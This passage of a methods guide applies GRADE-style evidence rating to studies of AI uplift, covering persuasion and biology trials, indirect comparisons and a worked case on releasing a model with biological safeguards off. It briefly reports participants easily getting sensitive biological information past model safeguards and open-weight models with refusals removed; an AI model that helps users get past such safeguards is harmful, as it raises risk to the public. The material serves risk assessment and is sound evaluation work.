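Participants with language models averaged higher scores on seven of the eight sets. After adjustment, their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for the control group. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%, or 3.6 times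 the control group's.

The control group was not allowed to use language models, and they searched through Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI Overviews. The researchers' platform recorded all model use there, but Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that people used models elsewhere. However, most people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. Any cheating would probably have reduced the measured uplift rather than produced it.

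Other features of the study may have helped the control group. A few participants found test questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one set. The ten people who alternated between conditions could have learned something from a model on one task and used it on a later task without one. In the one set where the model group did not score higher, both groups had received the key scientific paper. Their scores were statistically similar, at 0.58 for the control group and 0.53 for the model group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. It also made the control group a much stronger comparator than novices using ordinary internet search, who would have to find the paper first.

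Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts, who could use the internet but couldn't use language models or consult colleagues. On a test of practical virology, novices with language models averaged 0.277, experts 0.222 and the control group 0.051. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, so the result doesn't show that novices with AI would beat experts who had more time or AI.

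Some tests in developers' reports have no control group of this kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes sample wording for a test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Nobody in that comparison uses the model, so it is only indirect evidence of uplift.

### One AI and several human comparators

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with an AI or human persuader, or with a chatbot about a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for a position on British policy. The researchers measured the other person's agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

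| Comparator | AI's advantage in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Chat about a neutral topic | About 12.9, by addition |
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7), within one experiment |

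A newspaper could therefore report that AI shifts opinions by 13 points or that it beats coached experts by four points. The neutral chat is the right comparator for asking whether a conversation with AI changes minds at all, and the human persuaders are the right one for asking what happens if a campaign replaces its staff with AI. People in the neutral group also talked to an AI model, but this isn't contamination, because the comparator is meant to be a conversation without persuasion.

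Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. A persuader could still have retyped a chatbot's suggestions from another screen. If the suggestions helped, this retyping would have reduced AI's lead, so it can't be the reason AI won.

The same rule may have exaggerated AI's lead over a real campaign, whose staff can paste in prepared answers. The human persuaders also couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. Speed and length seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same message length and speed as the coached debaters, its advantage over them was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). For a question about campaigns that use prepared text or AI drafts, this difference in the comparator justifies rating down.

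The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was "more than 3x more effective" comes from dividing the first increase by the second, so it depends on the neutral chat as well as on the canvassers.

AI's lead in the policy experiments had shrunk to 1.5 points at follow-up 5 to 10 months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. If someone who talks to a campaign's AI would otherwise have talked to nobody, comparing the AI with canvassers understates its effect.

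The table below matches each study to some target questions. "Directly" refers only to the people, tools and outcomes in the study.

| Study and comparator | Answers directly | Answers indirectly | Doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and OpenAI, 2024: internet | Whether the models of that time helped people plan or find information | Whether those models raised the risk of an attack | What a 2026 model adds to existing models |
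| Anthropic, 2025: internet | Whether Claude Opus 4 helped people with the trial's tasks | Whether it raised the risk of an attack | What it added to rival models of 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues: internet with AI blocked | Whether the models of 2025 helped novices with biology tasks on a computer | Whether they would help novices in a laboratory | What a 2026 model adds to the models of 2025 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: human persuaders and a neutral chat | Whether AI changes opinions in text conversations more than human strangers do | Whether AI would beat campaign staff who have prepared text or AI drafts | Whether AI would beat people speaking face to face |

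### Comparing two tools that no study has compared

Questions in the last column sometimes become answerable when researchers combine two studies. Suppose nobody has compared a new model (A) with internet search (C), but one study has compared A with an older model (B), and another has compared B with C. The indirect estimate is:

ratio for A against C = ratio for A against B × ratio for B against C

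Both ratios have to be of the same kind, such as two odds ratios. To find the confidence interval, researchers take the natural logarithm of each ratio, add the logarithms, and combine the standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares, and taking the square root. The standard error of a logarithm is roughly ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit) ÷ 3.92. This method requires the two estimates to come from separate groups of participants.

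For B against C, the odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues will do. The result for the new model is invented.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Logarithm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model against models of 2025 | 1.50 | 0.90 to 2.50 | 0.405 | 0.261 |
| Models of 2025 against internet search | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | 1.426 | 0.245 |
| New model against internet search | 6.24 | 3.1 to 12.6 | 1.831 | 0.358 |

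If 5% of answers are correct with search alone, an odds ratio of 6.24 implies that about 25% are correct with the new model, with an interval from about 14% to 40%. The combined estimate has a larger standard error than either of the estimates used to calculate it.

The calculation assumes that the studies are alike in everything else that affects the size of the effect. That assumption could fail if the study of the new model recruited biology students while the other recruited novices, or if one had harder tasks. B also has to be the same in both studies. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues could use several models together, so the calculation would be misleading if the newer study gave its control group only one of them for an afternoon.

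More often, two studies each compare a different model with internet search, and a developer wants to compare the models with each other. The same formula works with one ratio inverted. Suppose a new model has an odds ratio of 6.0 against search, with an interval from 3.5 to 10.3. Multiplying 6.0 by 1/4.16 gives 1.44 for the new model against the models of 2025, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.0. Both studies show clearly that AI beats search, but together they can't show whether the new model is better than the old ones, worse or about the same. The calculation also requires "search" to mean the same thing in both studies.

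Effects in percentage points are subtracted instead of multiplied. The debaters and canvassers in the persuasion research never took part in the same experiment, but both were compared with a neutral chat. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the chat did and the canvassers 6.9 points more, so the debaters appear to be 1.4 points more persuasive. The assumption of similarity is more plausible here than usual because both groups argued about the same set of issues on the same platform.

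SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* explains that an indirect comparison is weaker evidence than a study that compares the two things directly. Under the *OphthoEvidence report*, a plan for a review of ways to prevent infection after eye injections, the certainty of an indirect estimate starts at the lowest certainty among the comparisons behind it. The reviewers lower it further if the studies differ in ways that would change the effect. If the evidence for A against B has moderate certainty and the evidence for B against C has low certainty, the certainty for A against C can't be higher than low.

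### A trusted comparator with weak evidence behind it

A comparator can match the question exactly and still mislead if people trust it more than the evidence allows. In *GRADE notes 5*, Nonino, Baldin and colleagues (2025) describe a panel considering azathioprine for multiple sclerosis in places with limited resources. The comparator was interferon, which had been a standard treatment for years. Small studies suggested, with very low certainty, that azathioprine was probably better. The panel then looked at larger trials of interferon against placebo and found that the evidence for interferon was also of very low certainty.

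This surprised some of the panel. The panel made a conditional recommendation for azathioprine where interferon or other treatments were unavailable or unaffordable, and concluded that it didn't have enough evidence to prefer azathioprine elsewhere. Some members would have ranked azathioprine first. Nonino and colleagues suggest that the panel could instead have added a new question about whether interferon itself works.

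An AI developer's previous model can become a trusted comparator in the same way. If it has been on sale for a year without a known disaster, a finding that the new model is no more dangerous will sound reassuring, even if the developer released the old one based on a few small tests.

Nonino and colleagues' solution would work here too. The developer can add a second question that compares the old model with internet search, and rate the evidence for it separately. If that evidence has very low certainty, so does any claim about the new model and search that depends on it.

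### When a result has aged out

Medical reviewers sometimes decide in advance to count old trials as indirect evidence. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, a review of ways to help people stop taking sedatives, does this for non-drug methods if most of the trials took place before 2000. One reason is that leaflets sent by post may be less effective in the digital age. Guidelines on diabetes technology have a similar problem because glucose monitors improve quickly. These guidelines have either left out studies of obsolete devices or included them and rated their evidence as less certain.

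AI studies become outdated much faster. *Measuring skill-based uplift* warns against using one study as a baseline for AI systems in general, because the systems change quickly. Like the model under test, the comparator can become outdated, for example when a company withdraws an old model or search engines start showing AI answers to everyone.

Whether this matters depends on the question. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons deliberately uses an outdated comparator, the tools of 2021. A trial whose control group had no AI will still match that comparator reasonably well in 2030, although the model it tested will be out of date. But the same trial is already out of date as an estimate of what a new model adds for people who have chatbots. At best it sets an upper limit, as the placebo trial did for burosumab.

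A result is too old to inform a current decision when the people concerned can no longer choose the comparator and no other study links that comparator to an option they do have. The clearest case is a trial whose comparator was an online model that the developer has since shut down, because nobody can now run the linking study. Researchers could guard against this by adding to each trial a third group that uses an archived open-weight model. Later researchers could give the same model to one of their own groups and use it as the shared comparator, B, in an indirect comparison.

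An old finding of no effect needs particular care. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibodies worked much less well against the omicron variants, and a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended against them without waiting for new trials. A panel assessing AI risk could likewise set aside the reassuring results of 2024 without waiting for new trials if tests showed that newer models were much more capable.

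## A worked case: AI help for novices in biology under three comparators

Suppose a developer has finished a new model in late 2026 and is considering releasing it without the safeguards that block dangerous questions about pathogens. The developer would like to drop the safeguards because they also block some harmless research, and it asks a panel for a recommendation.

The panel's population is adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in a biology laboratory. The intervention is a year's access to the model as an online service, with web search on, biological safeguards off and no coaching. The four outcomes are deaths from a mass-casualty attack, attempted attacks, completion of a laboratory sequence (a surrogate), and benefit to legitimate research. The research benefit goes to scientists rather than novices, so strictly it needs its own question, but keeping it in the same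 table lets the panel see what it would be giving up.

The three versions below differ only in the comparator. A developer that had already decided to sell the model in some form would need a fourth version, in which the comparator is the same model with its safeguards on.

The importance scores and certainty ratings illustrate the method and are not a published GRADE assessment. They rest on a brief search for trials, whereas a real panel would commission a systematic review for every outcome. The search did not cover how often people attempt or carry out mass-casualty attacks, so some cells read "not searched". "Empty" means that a search found nothing.

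### The trial closest to the question

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the most relevant trial between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

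Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no teaching. Using harmless materials, they worked on five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available to them in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The control group had search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI answers in search results. The rules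 barred both groups from getting outside help or studying the tasks at home.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence (primary outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Completed the cell task, among the 128 people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
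| Core sequence, later Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical single task, later Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's. For the primary outcome, its interval runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

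Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results look better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. It also finished the cell task about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02). The only significant difference in success rates was in the cell task, and only among people with good attendance. That result came from one of four secondary comparisons, with a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and no adjustment for the number of comparisons. These results are suggestive, but a regulator shouldn't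 base a policy on them.

The Bayesian estimates come from a model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing the data. It pools all five tasks, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task, it gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps, with a best estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42. Cubing 1.42 does not give the effect on three tasks. The result would be nearly 2.9, but the same model estimates an effect of 1.32 on the core sequence.

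The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial. It and another funder each had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation. They also registered the trial in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These are good protections against bias, which is not the trial's main weakness.

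### Why the novices failed

Many people read the primary result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and can't easily get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and people who used the models more weren't clearly better at the cell task. These findings fit that reading.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

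Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later went through the participants' chats and notebooks to find out how often this happened. They looked at choosing the right materials, a step in the DNA task that people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the correct materials. According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

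That is a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage, compared with 21% (12 of 56) from the original count. Better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But wrong answers were clearly a large part of the problem, and newer models can reduce those more easily than they can improve a novice's pipetting. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better.

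### Version one: internet search without AI

> Among adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on laboratory experience, does a year's access to the new model as an online service (with web search on, biological safeguards off and no coaching), compared with **internet search with AI answers blocked**, change deaths from mass-casualty attacks within two years, attempted attacks, completion of a laboratory sequence, or benefit to legitimate research?

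The question's comparator and level of experience almost exactly match those of the trial's control group. Everyone in the trial had a four-hour lesson on using language models, and the question excludes such training, but few raters would mark the evidence down for that difference.

The trial starts at high certainty because it was randomised. It loses two levels for imprecision because it had only nine successes in total. It would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same kind of test. It loses another level for indirectness because its models date from 2025 and the question is about a 2026 model that probably makes fewer mistakes. Its final rating is very low. If the question had been about the models of mid-2025, the rating would have been low.

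| Outcome | Importance | Evidence | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from a mass-casualty attack | 9 (critical) | Attack rates not searched; the trial serves as a surrogate | Very low | The trial covers only a few of the steps before an attack, with older models |
| Attempted attacks | 6 (important) | Five cases of worrying use by working scientists | No estimate | No rate, no comparison group, no proof of intent, no novices |
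| Completed laboratory sequence | Surrogate for the first row | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Very low | Two levels for imprecision, one for older models |
| Benefit to legitimate research | 7 (critical) | One project on protein costs; a report on scientists' use of AI | Very low | No suitable comparison group |

The trial does not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that advanced models could do. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI did help novices, would be even less direct evidence.

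The five cases come from Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company banned working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons, but said it couldn't assert that they intended harm. The cases show that the concern isn't purely hypothetical, but a panel can't learn from them how many novices would attempt an attack or whether access to AI changes that number.

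On the benefit of AI help, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. The project made a protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 that another team had reported. But people chose the problem and improved two of the ingredients, and the comparator was the other team's published record, not the same laboratory without AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. Neither source measures how much research the safeguards hold back, which matters most here.

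The overall certainty is very low because it matches the lowest certainty among the critical outcomes. CDC's *Chapter 10* adds that when a panel changes which outcomes it treats as critical, the overall rating can't be higher than the rating for the critical harm. The developer therefore couldn't raise the overall rating by collecting excellent evidence on benefits alone.

A panel could use this table to make a conditional recommendation to keep the safeguards on until somebody has tested the new model in the same way. It could also recommend access only as part of research, a category in Schünemann and colleagues' GRADE handbook. For example, vetted scientists could use the model without safeguards while the developer recorded what they gained.

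It couldn't recommend release on the grounds that AI doesn't help novices, because the trial's results are compatible with a large effect even for 2025 models. A strong recommendation against release would also be hard to defend under GRADE's exception for possible catastrophes, because the evidence on benefits is as weak as the rest of the evidence.

### Version two: the developer's previous model

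> Among adults with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, does a year's access to the new model as an online service (web search on, biological safeguards off, no coaching), compared with **a year's access to the developer's previous model (web search and its present safeguards on)**, change deaths from mass-casualty attacks within two years, attempted attacks, completion of a laboratory sequence, or benefit to legitimate research?

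This comparison contains two changes, a better model and the loss of the safeguards. To learn how much each contributed, the panel would need another comparison in which the previous model's safeguards were off.

How much difference the safeguards make depends on how well they work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the 2025 models despite the safeguards. This figure reflects participants' own impressions, and some of them had experience testing models. Anthropic says its recent models have stronger safeguards, so removing those could make more difference.

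A brief search of preprints found no laboratory trial of a 2026 model, and no uplift trial in biology whose control group had an AI model. The search may have missed one, but such trials are slow. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the Active Site trial took the full attention of a team of four for over a year. METR expects later trials to be quicker now that researchers have learned how to run them.

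Without a trial, the panel has tests of models working alone. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared generations of models for RAND and found that many test questions no longer separate one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, in which agents interpret raw experimental data.

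Such gains may not reach the people who use the models. On the virology test Zhang and colleagues gave novices, those with AI averaged about 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times article. The models weren't all the same in the two cases, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often beat novices using them. A novice who doesn't know what to ask or which answer to trust can miss much of the benefit of a better model.

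Developers' statements also point towards an increase. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models. It had therefore given the two earlier models lighter restrictions (*Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, The Indian Express). These statements are about skilled users, though, and the panel's question is about novices.

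| Outcome | Importance | Evidence | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from a mass-casualty attack | 9 (critical) | Attack rates not searched; no trial to serve as a surrogate | No estimate | Test scores can't be converted into deaths |
| Attempted attacks | 6 (important) | The same five cases | No estimate | They don't compare users of one model with users of another |
| Completed laboratory sequence | Surrogate for the first row | Empty; tests of models alone suggest a rise | No estimate | No novices took part in those tests |
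| Benefit to legitimate research | 7 (critical) | OpenAI's test of routine laboratory tasks | Very low | A developer's own test, with no scientists using the model |

Two of the rows now have less evidence than in version one, but the panel can say more about the direction of the effect, because a better model with fewer restrictions is unlikely to help novices less than its predecessor did. Nobody can say whether it would help one more person in a hundred or twenty more.

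A panel could therefore conditionally recommend that the developer not remove the safeguards and not reuse the previous model's lighter restrictions just because nothing went wrong with them. It couldn't say how much the change would add or whether the previous model was acceptable.

### Version three: the best open-weight model

> Among adults with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, does a year's access to the new model (as an online service, with web search on, biological safeguards off and no coaching), compared with **a year's access to the open-weight model that scored highest on a named biology test on 1 November 2026 (with web search on and its refusals removed)**, change deaths from mass-casualty attacks within two years, attempted attacks, completion of a laboratory sequence, or benefit to legitimate research?

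The developer would probably like this version best, because it is likely to show the smallest increase.

| Outcome | Importance | Evidence | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from a mass-casualty attack | 9 (critical) | Attack rates not searched; no trial to serve as a surrogate | No estimate | Nothing to base one on |
| Attempted attacks | 6 (important) | Not searched | No estimate | Anthropic's cases concern its own closed models |
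| Completed laboratory sequence | Surrogate for the first row | Empty for trials; other biology tests of open-weight models not searched | No estimate | The British estimates of the open-weight lag concern hacking |
| Benefit to legitimate research | 7 (critical) | Not searched | No estimate | Scientists may also be able to use the open-weight model |

An almost blank table supports neither the claim that the new model adds nothing nor the claim that it adds something. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't help, because its control group had no AI and its AI group used only closed models. An indirect comparison would need a trial comparing the open-weight model with internet search, as well as a trial of the new model.

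Under the GRADE handbook, a panel can also make no recommendation, and a panel asked only this version of the question should probably do that. It could list the evidence that would change its mind, starting with tests of both models on the same biology tasks and evidence on whether people who lose access to one model would switch to the other.

If good evidence showed that the two models were equally helpful, the panel could say that keeping the safeguards on would prevent little additional harm. It couldn't call the situation safe, because every developer could make the same argument by pointing to the other developers' models.

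In the meantime the developer still has to decide, and keeping the safeguards on is easier to reverse. The developer can switch them off later, but switching them back on wouldn't remove the knowledge people had already gained.

### What better evidence would change

Suppose a large trial with four groups found that 7% of novices completed the sequence with internet search, 12% with the previous model, 18% with the best open-weight model and 20% with the new model. These numbers are invented. The last column gives the approximate number of people each group would need for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, again with a one-sided test.

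| Comparator | Success with comparator | Success with new model | Difference (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 7% | 20% | 13 | 115 |
| Previous model, safeguards on | 12% | 20% | 8 | 355 |
| Best open-weight model | 18% | 20% | 2 | 6,600 |

The panel would get three different answers from one flawless trial, depending on the comparator. The panel might advise against release under the first comparator and see little reason to object under the third.

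The closer the comparator is to the new model, the larger the trial has to be (last column), and no one is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial with 13,200 novices. If a developer ran a trial of ordinary size with an open-weight comparator, it would probably find no significant difference even if the new model added a few points. To support release, the developer would have to state in advance the largest increase it would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the increase lay below that limit.

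### A checklist for other people's questions

1. Does the question lead to a decision that somebody can make? "Is AI dangerous for biology?" doesn't.
2. Does it keep the people who use the model apart from the people who might be harmed?
3. Could you set up the intervention from the description? Look for the model's version, the date, the safeguards, the tools, the length of access and any coaching.
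4. Does it name one comparator, with a date? If the comparator is "internet search", find out whether that includes AI answers.
5. Is the comparator what people would have if the decision went the other way?
6. Would another reasonable comparator reverse the conclusion? If so, the author should report both, along with the total risk.
7. Did the author choose the outcomes before looking at the evidence, and do they include benefits as well as harms?
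8. Are the surrogates labelled, with the outcome they stand in for still in the table?
9. Does "material" or "significant" come with a number, and is that number a ratio or a difference in percentage points?
10. What did the control group actually use, and how does anyone know?
11. If a study found no effect, is its interval narrow enough to exclude an effect that would matter?
12. Can you tell an outcome that nobody searched for from one that a search found no evidence on, and both of these from an event that researchers looked for and didn't see?
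13. Are the model and the comparator still the ones people can choose between today?
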